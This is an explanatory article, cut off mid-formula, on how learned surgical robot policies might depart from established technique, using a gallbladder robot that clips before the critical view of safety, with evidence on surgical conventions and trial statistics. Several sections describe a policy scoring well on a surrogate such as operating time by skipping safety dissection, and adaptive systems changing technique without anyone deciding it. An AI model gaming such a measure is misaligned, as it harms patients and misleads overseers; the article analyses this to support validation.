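# When surgical AI departs from established technique: validating the change before patients depend on it

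## What counts as a surgical AI changing technique, and does any system do it?

A surgical robot is a machine that holds and moves instruments during an operation. In most models used in hospitals today, the robot's arms reproduce the hand movements of a surgeon sitting at a console. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the American company Intuitive. Engineers have begun to add software that uses camera images and sensor readings to determine what the instruments should do next. Its makers train this software, usually on recordings of surgeons at work, rather than writing its rules by hand. The result is called a policy, a learned rule that turns what the system senses into its next action.

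Surgeons have always changed their methods, often but not always for the better. *Conceptualising Surgical Innovation* (Birchley, Ives and colleagues, 2019) cites anaesthesia and antisepsis alongside operations that many surgeons adopted and later abandoned because they did harm, including an early bypass operation for obesity and the use of a powered blade to cut up uterine fibroids inside the body. Each of these changes began as a surgeon's idea, and colleagues could ask for the reasoning behind it, but a learned policy can come to operate differently from the surgeons it learned from without anyone having thought of the change. Whether that has happened yet depends partly on what counts as a change of technique.

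### Adaptation and deviation

An established technique, or convention, is the way of doing an operation, or a step of it, that training programmes teach and most surgeons follow. It covers a range of practice, because patients' anatomy and surgeons' habits vary. An adaptation is an adjustment to the individual patient that stays within that range. A deviation is a change in what happens to the patient that falls outside it. A robot may move its arms in ways no human wrist could, but if it prepares the same vessel in the same way and leaves the same clips on it, it is still following the established technique, because what happens to the patient has not changed.

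A surgeon joining two ends of bowel may find one edge fragile and set the stitch a few millimetres further back. Surgeons learn to do this in training, so it is an adaptation, and it would also be one if a robot did it for the same reason. But if the robot set every stitch further back, even in firm tissue, the adjustment would no longer be an adaptation because it would not depend on the patient's tissue. Any single stitch would still look unremarkable, so the shift would only become visible across many cases.

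A change in the order of steps is harder to classify. In gallbladder removal, the surgeon closes two tubes, a duct and an artery, with clips. Axel Krieger, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, told the trade magazine Medical Design Briefs in November 2025 that if a robot announces it will clip the artery, a surgeon might reply, "No, clip the duct first." Either order closes the same two tubes, so a swap is probably within the range. But order matters when one step makes the next one safe. Cutting a tube before identifying it uses all the usual steps and is still plainly a deviation.

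Leaving out a safety step is a deviation even when the patient comes to no harm. It is also easy to overlook because the only sign of it may be a shorter operation, whereas an extra step is visible on the video.

Surgeons have tried for years to define when a variation in technique becomes an innovation that calls for study and oversight. The Royal College of Surgeons of England acknowledged in *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019) that there is still no consensus. Its guide reproduces a 2015 definition by researchers at Macquarie University in Australia, who call a technique innovative if it differs from the standard one by being altogether new, new to that part of the body or new to that group of patients. Their examples include a different position or size of incision, so even small changes can qualify. They therefore add three questions about the degree of change,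 asking whether the likely outcomes are unknown, whether the results would be worth publishing or suit wider uptake, and whether the surgeon or team needs special preparation.

The answer to all of these questions is no for the stitch moved to suit fragile tissue, and probably for the swapped clips too. For the missing safety step, every answer is yes, because nobody knows how often patients come to harm when this particular system omits it, other surgeons would want to read the result, and the team in the room would need to prepare. Omitting the step therefore counts as an innovation, although nothing about it is new in the ordinary sense.

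But the same researchers' checklist for hospitals might well miss it. Its questions are whether this hospital and this surgeon have used all the techniques, instruments and devices before, and whether their use is routine for this indication and this kind of patient. A system that skips part of a dissection still uses the usual clips on the usual kind of patient, so whoever fills in the form could answer "yes" throughout. The checklist is also meant to identify *planned* innovations. It works only if somebody knows before the operation that something will be different, which may not be the case with a learned policy.

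Birchley and colleagues object to it on other grounds. They argue that "new" is about as vague as "innovative". Most changes are small steps from what went before, so the label is easy to avoid, and the questions are so broad that they produce false alarms, which the surgeon then has to sort. They also doubt that surgeons should judge their own work, given their conflicts of interest. That objection seems stronger for a commercial system, where the company that profits from a change might also be the one describing it. Birchley and colleagues would drop the word "innovation" from regulation and look for objective signs that the risk to patients has changed. One of the older definitions they collect already includes "a different risk profile from standard practice" among its criteria. This looks like the better test for a machine, because it doesn't require an inventor who intended the change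 and it catches omissions.

However a change in technique is defined, someone has to record it. *Concise stakeholder-informed tool for reporting modifications to innovative surgical procedures and devices* (2026) explains that when a harmful modification goes unreported, others may repeat it unknowingly. With software, a harmful modification is repeated without a second surgeon having to think of it, because every robot that runs the policy makes the same change.

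### A gallbladder system that cuts early

The gallbladder is a sac under the liver that stores bile. A tube called the cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips the cystic duct and the artery that supplies the gallbladder shut, then cuts both. The main bile duct runs close by, and in inflamed or scarred tissue it can look just like the cystic duct. If the surgeon cuts the main bile duct by mistake, the patient often needs another, larger operation, and the liver can be permanently damaged.

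Surgeons guard against this with a rule called the critical view of safety. Before cutting, the surgeon clears the fat and scar tissue from the space between the gallbladder, its duct and the liver, and frees the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver. The surgeon may cut only after seeing that two structures, and no others, enter the gallbladder. The rule lengthens every operation to prevent an injury that happens in few of them. The strength of the evidence for it is a separate question.

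A robot might learn to clip and cut after a less complete dissection. Its operations would be shorter, and most of its patients would go home well, as most would have anyway. It might injure more bile ducts, the same number, or conceivably fewer, since dissecting close to a duct carries its own risk. The first few dozen cases would not settle which. It would be immediately clear, though, that the robot was deviating, because it would be leaving out part of a safety step for reasons unrelated to the individual patient.

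### Four routes to the same shortcut

The robot might arrive at its shortcut within a single operation, even if it is a locked system, meaning its policy stays the same between releases. A patient's unusual anatomy could produce camera images to which that policy responds by clipping early. An inspector who compared the software from before and after the operation would find no difference.

The maker can also change the system's technique by retraining it. For example, the company might add recordings from a group of very fast surgeons and release the result as version 2. This kind of change can at least be traced to a date, a file and someone who decided to release it.

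If its updates were automatic, an adaptive system, whose policy changes after release as new data come in, could change technique without anyone deciding that it should. Each update might be too small to notice, but a year of updates could add up to a different operation. The *SRT-H* project page (2025), which describes an experimental gallbladder robot, says that moments of human intervention should ideally become learning opportunities so that the system keeps improving.

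AI can also change technique while the surgeon still controls the instruments. For instance, a company might update a device already in use with an overlay that colours the cystic duct green once the software identifies it. Surgeons who come to trust the overlay may stop dissecting sooner. The maker of TruDi, a real navigation system for sinus surgery, added AI to it after release.

### Why a policy departs from the surgeons it learned from

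Sometimes the policy may have found something better. A full dissection might add little in a slim patient whose anatomy is easy to see, and a system with data from thousands of cases could detect that before surgeons did. The scope for such discoveries depends on the training. Imitation learning, which copies recorded demonstrations, pulls the policy towards what surgeons already do. Reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to improve a score, can reach actions that no demonstrator showed. Long and colleagues trained policies this way in a simulator and then used them in a live animal for three assistive tasks: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips.

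That summary of Long's work comes from a September 2026 preprint by Yee, Oh and colleagues at Seoul National University and the Korean company Rosota. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* describes a robot that learned to remove a rabbit's appendix. The preprint also reports in detail what went wrong along the way, which makes it useful for understanding the less flattering causes.

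One cause is bad copying. Yee and colleagues deliberately did not give the policy a reading of how far each instrument's jaws were open. They explain that with this reading, the policy learns "it is closed now, so keep closing". In the recordings, a closed jaw is usually still closed a tenth of a second later, so the policy can fit the data well without learning why the surgeon closed the jaw. The gallbladder robot could go wrong in the same way. If the surgeons in its recordings mostly placed the first clip after about the same amount of dissecting, the policy might learn to rely on that amount instead of the view they were waiting for.

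A policy may also do well on the wrong measure. If the makers of the gallbladder robot reward it for removing the gallbladder quickly, it can score higher by skipping dissection, because an injured bile duct often shows only days later, after the scoring is over. Operating time is a surrogate outcome here, a quick measure that stands in for what matters to the patient. The rabbit team had a milder version of this problem when they compared 31 candidate designs in a simulator. They counted how often an instrument strained too far against its trocar, the tube through which it enters the abdomen. That count alone would have favoured designs that did nothing, so they had to require progress as well.

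Closeness to the surgeon's recorded movements was also a poor measure of performance. As Yee and colleagues let training alter more of the image-processing part of the network, the average error against held-out recordings fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated episodes that ended in a trocar violation rose from 6% to 69%. Each design had only 16 episodes, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two extremes.

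Finally, the system may meet patients or equipment unlike anything in its training. The rabbit robot had a separate program that estimated from the camera picture which phase the operation had reached: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. On a test rig with a rabbit cadaver, this program jumped to the last phase within a median of 10.6 seconds. In the live animals, with a different endoscope, it agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of the control steps. Of the problems in these experiments, this is the most similar to the gallbladder robot's fault, because the system's own interpretation of the scene moved to cutting too early. The team had the surgeon enter the phase on a keyboard instead.

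These causes can look alike on video. The recording shows a clip applied early, but it takes further work to find out whether the policy had learned to skip unnecessary dissection or had misidentified the current step of the operation.

### What exists in late 2026

Researchers grade surgical robots by level of autonomy, meaning how much of an operation the robot decides and does without the surgeon. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes the usual scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and comes from the one for self-driving vehicles. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) used a version that starts at 1 to grade the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots.

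| Level | Name | What the robot does | Robots, of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon does everything | Not on this scale |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Carries out a pre-programmed action for one task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
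| 4 | High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with little human intervention | 0 |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Operates with no surgeon involved | 0 |

The robots at level 3 mill bone for knee and hip replacements, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Later accounts tend to overstate what they do. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026), for example, describes the level 3 systems as capable of suturing or handling tissue, which matches none of the three in Lee and colleagues' table. Experts also disagree on the grades. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea.

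A robot can have a high grade without using machine learning. The bone mill and the eye laser run a programmed sequence that a surgeon has approved, and they will run it the same way until someone reprograms them. Only two of the 49 robots had machine learning in their FDA submissions, where it helped with tasks such as steering the camera, taking measurements and matching the patient's position to the scans. The evidence behind the clearances was generally thin. Only 19 of the 49 robots had data from clinical testing, including all three at level 3.

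Learned policies that handle tissue are still at the laboratory and animal stage. The best-known is SRT-H (Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer), which Kim, Chen and colleagues tested on pig gallbladders outside the body (*SRT-H*, 2025). It has two levels. Every three seconds the upper level, a planner, uses the five latest camera frames to produce a plain-English instruction for the next step, a flag for whether something needs correcting, and a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower level receives the corrective instruction if the flag is up and the ordinary one otherwise. It turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of arm movement.

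The self-correction comes from the training data. Besides ordinary demonstrations, the team recorded a second set in which a person deliberately put the robot into a failed state, with a missed grasp or a crooked gripper, and then showed it how to recover. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives about 17 hours of recordings from 34 gallbladders, cut into roughly 16,000 labelled sequences; the developers' page lists about 18,000 demonstrations. In one test video, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to one without help. Clipping both together would be a serious deviation.

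SRT-H completed all 17 steps of the clipping and cutting on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, with no human correction, though people loaded the clips and swapped the tools, as a nurse would. The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less, and more smoothly, than an expert surgeon but took nearly 41% longer. Eight successes out of eight is impressive, but the sample is small. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in twenty.

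The 17 steps cover only clipping and cutting. The dissection that produces the critical view of safety comes before them, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a learned policy would wait for that view. The robot also did not have to deal with bleeding or breathing. Krieger, the senior author, has contrasted SRT-H with his group's 2022 robot, which needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. The Robot Report quotes him as saying the new system is "like teaching a robot to navigate any road". In the terms used above, he is claiming adaptation, and the results on eight excised organs support that claim. He told Medical Design Briefs that surgeons' spoken corrections were used in training, that the system no longer needed them by the time of the test, and that tests on live animals come next.

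Yee and colleagues have since tested a different policy in live animals. They clipped small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. They then ran the resulting policy on four other rabbits, using two general-purpose robot arms and live electrosurgery, the current that cuts and seals tissue. In each animal the surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, told the system which phase it was in and could take over at any moment. The policy completed the task in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds from the first approach to the cut. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the attempt before the policy had done anything, and the surgeon completed the operation by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later. The researchers believe this is the first time a learned policy has activated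 electrosurgery in a living body, and they explicitly do not claim full autonomy. A test on four animals in a single day provides little evidence about safety, but it does show that a learned policy can now make the irreversible cut, so the question of when it cuts is now a practical one.

Surgeons remotely steered the robots throughout the operations that drew more press in July 2026, so any change of technique would have been the surgeons' own. ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) reported on this work at the University of California San Diego, in which human-shaped robots took part in two operations, at least one of them a gallbladder removal. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* says that in the second operation two robots "finished the operation solo", which is easy to misread as meaning that they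 operated without a surgeon's control.

No public report known by early October 2026 describes a learned policy carrying out surgery on a person by itself. In September, Nordqvist (2026) wrote in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control the operation in hospitals. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 129 studies of AI for use during robotic operations and found none in humans. However, the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such surgery has happened. Vasey and colleagues suggest that companies may hold results back to protect intellectual property, or may describe a finished robot without mentioning the AI inside it.

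No one has publicly documented a released system that changed surgical technique on its own. The closest claim comes from Venus Concept's marketing, which says its hair-transplant robot, ARTAS iX, "learns new patterns to deliver continuous improvement". Lee and colleagues found no machine learning in the FDA's summary for the device and did not try to explain the discrepancy. If the marketing is accurate, a robot that learns in use has been harvesting follicles from patients for some years, and the public record does not show whether its technique has changed.

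## How much evidence stands behind a surgical convention?

A gallbladder robot that clips and cuts early breaks a rule that surgeons teach widely, and many people would assume that the surgeons are right. They would reason that surgeons have used the established technique on a great many patients and see when it fails. On this view, surgeons drop methods that fail and copy methods that work, so a technique still in use after decades has passed a long test, even if nobody ever ran a trial of it.

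There is something to every step of this argument, but how much depends on the kind of harm at stake.

### What surgeons can learn from experience

A large number of operations is weaker evidence for a convention than it seems. If nearly every surgeon performs a step the same way, a million operations show how patients fare with the step but not how they would fare without it. Most surgeons also do what their teachers did, so their agreement does not mean that each of them has tested the convention independently.

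Surgeons are more likely to notice failures that are common and appear quickly. If a clip slips off an artery, the patient bleeds within minutes, so the surgeon can connect the bleeding to the clip. Conventions about securing blood vessels therefore deserve a good deal of trust. Injury to the main bile duct is much harder to learn from. Suppose that surgeons injure it in one operation in 300, and that one surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year. She would expect one injury in three years. With a shortcut that doubled the risk, she would expect two, but she would have about a 13% chance of seeing none. A colleague who did the same number of operations with the safer method would have about a 26% chance of seeing two or more. If they compared results, they could wrongly conclude that the shortcut was safer.

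Late harms are even harder to detect. In coronary bypass surgery, surgeons traditionally stop the heart while a machine pumps the blood. In the 1990s, observational studies linked operating on the beating heart ("off-pump") with better early results, and the practice became popular again. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes randomised trials that followed patients for longer. In a trial of 2,203 patients, the risk of dying within five years was 28% higher after off-pump surgery (95% confidence interval 3% to 58%). A larger trial, with 4,752 patients, found practically no difference in a combined measure of deaths, strokes, heart attacks, kidney failure and repeat procedures. It is therefore uncertain how much harm off-pump surgery does, but neither trial found the long-term benefit that would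 have justified the switch. Like off-pump surgery, the gallbladder robot's shortcut is a departure from established technique that would look good in early results.

Experience can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. People tend to have surgery when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would have improved without it. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* lists this among the reasons doctors expect more from treatments than the evidence supports.

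The last step, that bad techniques die out, is true of some, such as the early obesity bypass mentioned above. But even a trial with a clear negative result often fails to end a practice. Wartolowska, Judge and colleagues (2014), in *Use of placebo controls in the evaluation of surgery*, found that most of the placebo-controlled surgical trials they reviewed led to no major change in practice. When two such trials found no benefit from vertebroplasty, the injection of cement into a broken vertebra, its defenders pointed to earlier trials in which patients had known which treatment they were getting. If surgeons can keep using a technique after a negative trial, everyday experience is unlikely to make them abandon it any faster.

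### What a convention does besides improving average outcomes

A technique may also survive for good reasons that don't show up in a comparison of average results. For one, surgeons have to be able to teach it. The critical view of safety is a rule that a trainee can learn, and a colleague can check from a photograph whether it was followed. A learned policy might identify the right moment to cut more accurately but give the people in the room nothing they could check.

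A convention can also warn surgeons that they need a different plan. Nassar, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving the critical view of safety in the difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, point out that difficult anatomy or disease can make the critical view impossible to obtain, and that surgeons need to recognise this and know what to do instead. One option is to remove only part of the gallbladder and stay away from the ducts. Failing to obtain the view is therefore a warning, and a robot that never attempts the full view loses it in the patients who need it most. In a trial made up mainly of easy cases, this loss would barely change the average result.

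Surgeons developed these conventions for human eyes and hands, so some steps may exist only to make up for human limits. A machine that could reliably see a duct through fat would have less need to clear the fat away. But a machine may also lack abilities that the convention takes for granted. Long experience with human surgeons is therefore weaker evidence that a machine needs every step, and also weaker evidence that those steps are enough to make it safe.

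### Radical mastectomy

The best-known surgical convention to fail when tested is the radical mastectomy, which the American surgeon William Halsted promoted. For much of the 20th century, surgeons treated breast cancer as standard by removing the whole breast, the lymph nodes in the armpit and the muscles of the chest wall. They reasoned that the cancer spread outwards in stages, through the nodes and then to the rest of the body, so a wide enough operation could remove it before it spread further.

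In 1971 Bernard Fisher and his colleagues in the National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), an American research group, began a randomised trial called B-04. Their report *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) covers 1,079 women whose armpit nodes felt normal and 586 whose nodes did not. Women in the first group had one of three treatments: radical mastectomy, removal of the breast followed by radiation, or removal of the breast alone, with the nodes taken out later only if cancer appeared in them. Women in the second group had one of the first two treatments.

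Survival did not differ significantly between treatments in either group. Among women with normal-feeling nodes, the hazard ratio for death after removal of the breast alone, compared with the radical operation, was 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.23). A hazard ratio of 1 means that patients die at the same rate under both treatments. After 25 years, 26% of the women who had only the breast removed were alive, compared with 25% of those who had the radical operation (Kim, Markushin and colleagues, 2019, *NSABP B-04 trial 25 years later*).

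The trial also undermined the theory behind the operation. Kim and colleagues point to its lymph node results. Among the women who had the radical operation despite normal-feeling nodes, pathologists found cancer in the nodes of about 40%. Because the women were assigned to groups at random, about 40% of those who kept their nodes must have had hidden cancer there too, but it surfaced in only about 20% of that group. So roughly half of the women left with hidden cancer in their nodes had no recurrence there in 25 years of follow-up.

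Surgeons could hardly have discovered this from their own practice, because they did the same operation on nearly everyone and the outcome took many years to appear. Fisher and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Mastectomy survival not enhanced by choosing radiation therapy over radical surgery*, wrote that when the trial began, people commonly regarded five years without disease as a likely cure. A substantial share of the recurrences and deaths came after five years.

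B-04 didn't prove that the two operations were equally good. It could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, according to its report, and the confidence interval includes a death rate up to 23% higher after the smaller operation. The case for the smaller operation rests partly on the lasting damage that the larger one did to every patient, which meant that the larger one needed justifying. The robot's shortcut has a weaker claim of this kind because it spares the patient only some dissection and time under anaesthetic.

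A second NSABP trial, B-06, began in 1976. It compared removal of the whole breast (mastectomy) with removal of only the tumour and a margin of tissue around it (lumpectomy), with or without radiation. *Twenty-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing total mastectomy, lumpectomy* (2002) reports on 1,851 women. Survival again did not differ significantly. Compared with mastectomy, the hazard ratio for death was 1.05 after lumpectomy alone and 0.97 after lumpectomy with radiation. But cancer came back in the same breast in 39.2% of the women who had lumpectomy alone, against 14.3% of those who also had radiation. The smaller operation therefore needed radiation to limit recurrence. Similarly, the gallbladder robot might be able to dissect less if it had another way to identify the ducts, such as an X-ray with dye during the operation.

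### How often trials overturn established practice

Radical mastectomy could be an exception. To find out how common such cases are, Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading medical journals for what they call medical reversals, which are practices already in use that are shown in a randomised trial to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. They covered 2003 to 2017 for two of the journals and 2011 to 2017 for the third. Of the 3,017 randomised trials they found, 1,644 tested established practices, and they counted 396 reversals among these, or about 24%. Vinay Prasad led an earlier search of a single journal, which found 146 reversals between 2001 and 2010.

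Most of the 396 have nothing to do with surgery. A third are medicines, and 81 are procedures. One of these is the operation to trim torn cartilage in an arthritic knee, which more than 465,000 Americans undergo each year, by one estimate. A trial comparing it with physical therapy found no significant difference in patients' physical function after six months.

A quarter is not a reliable estimate of how many conventions are wrong, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer to publish surprises. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if it was in guidelines or in use outside trials, even if it wasn't widespread. Systematic reviews confirmed only 53% of the reversals; for the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals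 in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. The proportion clearly depends on which journals are searched, but it was not negligible in either search.

Trials with a sham operation as the control give more direct evidence about surgery. Patients in the control group get the anaesthetic or sedation, and often the incision, but not the part of the operation that is supposed to help. Wartolowska and colleagues found 53 such trials up to November 2013. In 27 of them, the real operation did no better than the sham. *Placebo-Controlled Trials in Surgery* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter definition of surgery and found only ten trials, eight of which did not show that the operation was superior.

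We can conclude little about gallbladder removal from these numbers. Half of the 53 trials had 60 patients or fewer, so some may have been too small to detect a real benefit. Many concerned pain or other symptoms that patients rate themselves, and none involved extensive dissection or opening the abdomen, chest or skull. The trials also tested whether an operation works at all. Nobody doubts that removing a diseased gallbladder works, and the question about the robot's shortcut is the narrower one of whether one step in the operation is worth keeping.

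Surgeons sometimes reply that certain practices are too obviously beneficial to need a trial. The usual comparison is with the parachute, after a tongue-in-cheek 2003 BMJ article pointed out that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes. By early 2016, papers citing that article had compared 35 medical practices to parachutes. Randomised trials had been started or at least planned for 22 of them. The trials showed a benefit for six practices, gave evidence against five and had mixed results for another five; trials of two more were halted and those of the other four were still under way. For the five beneficial practices where the size of the benefit could be calculated, it ranged from 11 to 31 patients helped per 100 treated, which is large for medicine but far smaller than the benefit of a parachute. A few of the 13 practices without a trial, such as surgery for acute bleeding between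 the skull and the brain's outer covering, are more plausibly comparable to parachutes.

The critical view of safety cannot be a parachute in this sense, because most patients would escape injury without it. At best, it spares a small number in every thousand. That benefit may well be worth having, but surgeons could not detect it without counting injuries.

### How often new treatments beat old ones

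The failure of some conventions does not make a new treatment likely to succeed. In 1997, Iain Chalmers, a British health researcher, asked how likely a new treatment is to be better than the established one before any trial has tested it. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) answered in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, using data from 743 publicly funded trials involving 297,744 patients. To avoid publication bias, they used complete series of trials that funders or research groups had registered by the time the trials began.

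New treatments did better slightly more than half the time, usually by a little. On average, they reduced the rate of the main bad outcome by about 9% and the death rate by about 5%. The results were spread almost evenly around no difference. The success rate had not changed in half a century.

An even split is roughly what we should expect if the system for approving trials works. A trial is ethical only under equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. If experts were usually right about which new treatments would win, it would have been unethical to randomise patients. The even split therefore describes only ideas that had already got through laboratory work, early studies, peer review and ethics committees, not ideas in general.

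The sample also includes less than 1% of all randomised trials, and its trials were mostly in cancer and never commercially funded. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of published trials in which new treatments did better in 74% of trials with for-profit sponsors and 56% of those with government or non-profit sponsors. *Treatment Success in Cancer* warns that such gaps may reflect weak comparison treatments or a failure to publish disappointing results, rather than better ideas. A company testing its own robot against established technique would have the same temptations.

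### The evidence for the critical view of safety

A strong anatomical argument supports the critical view. The main bile duct does not enter the gallbladder, so a surgeon who has seen exactly which structures do enter it should not mistake that duct for the cystic duct. The rationale for radical mastectomy was also persuasive, but it depended on a theory about how cancer spreads, which surgeons could not observe while operating. The argument for the critical view is considerably more trustworthy because surgeons can check the relevant structures in each patient.

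There is less evidence from outcomes, and no large randomised trial appears to have tested whether the critical view prevents bile duct injuries. In *Critical view of safety faster and safer technique during laparoscopic cholecystectomy?*, Zarin, Khan and colleagues (2018) compared the critical view with the older infundibular technique in 438 patients at a hospital in Peshawar. In the infundibular technique, the surgeon identifies the cystic duct by following it to where it widens into the gallbladder. At the illustrative rate of one injury in 300 operations, a study of that size would produce one or two injuries, too few to show which technique is safer, though it provides much better evidence about operating time.

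Other studies have no comparison group. Ismaeil (2024), in *Avoidance of bile duct injury in laparoscopic cholecystectomy with feasible intraoperative resources*, followed 419 patients whose surgeon aimed for the critical view and used a groove on the liver as a second landmark. A low injury rate in such a series is reassuring, but it could equally come from a careful surgeon or easy cases. Giménez, Houghton and colleagues (2018), in *The critical view of safety prevents the appearance of biliary injuries?*, asked surgeons whether they knew the elements of the view and looked for a link between that knowledge and injuries. Only 446 of the 2,096 surgeons they contacted replied, and surgeons who know the elements probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

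Comparing operations in which surgeons achieved the view with those in which they did not is misleading, because inflammation and scarring make the view harder to obtain and injury more likely. Operations without the view would therefore have more injuries even if achieving it protected nobody.

Surgeons also follow the convention less often than its status suggests. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) reports that surgeons achieved the view in only 31 of 97 operations in Yemen. That is one small series, and other hospitals may do much better. But because injury is rare, most operations without the full view will end well, and each one makes the view seem slightly less necessary to the surgeon. A policy trained on recordings of such operations could also learn to treat the view as unnecessary.

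The critical view rests on a good anatomical argument and on observational studies that are too small or too confounded to settle whether it works. These weaknesses don't show that it is useless. The support is enough to keep it as the default, since dropping it risks a grave injury to save some minutes, but it doesn't rule out that a machine could find something better.

### How far one positive trial should change minds

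Suppose the maker of the gallbladder robot runs a randomised trial and the early cut comes out better. How likely it is to be truly better depends on the quality of the trial and on how promising the idea was beforehand.

Take a trial with 80% power and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which are ordinary values. If the deviation really is better by the amount the trial was designed to detect, the trial has an 80% chance of a positive result. If it is no better, the trial still has a 2.5% chance of a positive result by luck. Write *p* for the share of such ideas that are truly better. The chance that an idea with a positive trial is truly better is then

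0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.025(1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 ideas, each tested in one trial. The last column gives the chance if a second, independent trial of the same design is also positive.

| Truly better, of 1,000 ideas | True positives | False positives | Chance that a positive idea is truly better | After a second positive trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 12.5 | 97% | 99.9% |
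| 100 | 80 | 22.5 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 8 | 24.75 | 24% | 91% |

The same trial result is close to conclusive in the first row and probably wrong in the last. The calculation treats every idea that isn't better than the convention as exactly equal to it. This makes it slightly too pessimistic, because worse ideas would pass by luck less often. It is too optimistic if the trial is too small. With 20% power instead of 80%, the figure in the middle row falls from 78% to 47%.

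Nobody has tested enough of a robot's ideas to know where they belong in this table. The trials that Djulbegovic and colleagues studied suggest that ideas that have passed the usual filters belong near the first row. A surgeon proposes few changes of technique in a career and has a reason for each. Colleagues, funders and ethics committees then stop many of the weak ones before a trial begins.

Software can generate thousands of variations in where to dissect, how far, in what order and when to clip. In an operation that already works well for most patients, most changes will make no difference or do harm, so the more freely a system searches, the smaller the share of its candidates that are improvements. One in a hundred is only an assumption, and it could be too high for an unfiltered search.

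Choosing the best performer from many variations makes a chance finding more likely. If 1,000 variations were all exactly as good as the established technique, and the maker tested each one at the 2.5% level, about 25 would appear to be better. The variation with the best results would probably have been tested on easier patients by chance, and its advantage would shrink or vanish in the next group. A maker that reported only that variation would be presenting a chance finding as a discovery.

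Screening candidate deviations before the trial can make a positive result much more reliable. Suppose that ten of 1,000 candidates are truly better, and that a preliminary test passes 80% of those ten and 5% of the rest. About eight good candidates and 50 others go forward, so the share of good ones rises from 1% to 14%. A deviation that then succeeds in the trial has an 84% chance of being truly better, compared with 24% without screening.

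That holds only if the screen measures what matters to the patient. Operating time is a poor measure because it rewards skipped dissection. The screen's errors must also be independent of the errors that produced the candidate. If a policy learned to cut early because its simulator makes ducts too easy to see, testing it again in the same simulator won't reveal the mistake.

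## What can records, simulators and animal tests show about a new technique?

A company with a thousand candidate shortcuts needs to discard most of them before it tries any on a patient. The cheapest way to start would be to run the software silently during real operations. The software receives the camera images and the company logs what the software would have done, while the surgeon operates as usual and never sees the log.

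Testing software on past records works well for diagnosis, because the right answer doesn't depend on the software. If a program marks a spot on a scan as cancer, a biopsy will show whether it was right. But the outcome of an operation depends on the technique used. Suppose the gallbladder robot would have clipped at minute 12, but the surgeon went on dissecting until minute 20. The patient's recovery reflects the surgeon's operation, so it can't show how the robot's would have turned out. The log also becomes harder to interpret after minute 12, because every later image shows tissue that the robot would have left alone.

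One part of the gallbladder question can still be answered with a silent test, because it is a matter of diagnosis. The surgeon's fuller dissection will usually show, a few minutes later, whether the tube the robot would have clipped was the cystic duct. The test can therefore catch a robot that mistakes one duct for another, but it can't show whether the robot's clips would have held or whether its instruments would have burned the duct.

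### Estimating outcomes from past operations

Some surgeons will have done what the robot proposes, at least occasionally. Off-policy evaluation can use records of their cases, treated under one policy, to estimate how a new policy would perform. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to the recorded operations that resemble what the new policy would have done.

The analyst first divides each operation into decisions. At each decision the record gives the situation *s* and the action *a* that the surgeon took. From all the records together, the analyst estimates *b*(*a*|*s*), the probability that surgeons take action *a* in situation *s*. The new policy has its own probability for the same action, π(*a*|*s*). An operation with *k* decisions then gets the weight

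*w* = [π(*a*₁|*s*₁) / *b*(*a*₁|*s*₁)] × [π(*a*₂|*s*₂) / *b*(*a*₂|*s*₂)] × … × [π(*a*ₖ|*s*ₖ) / *b*(*a*ₖ|*s*ₖ)].

If *R* is the outcome of an operation, say 1 for a bile duct injury and 0 for none, the estimated injury rate under the new policy, over *n* recorded operations, is

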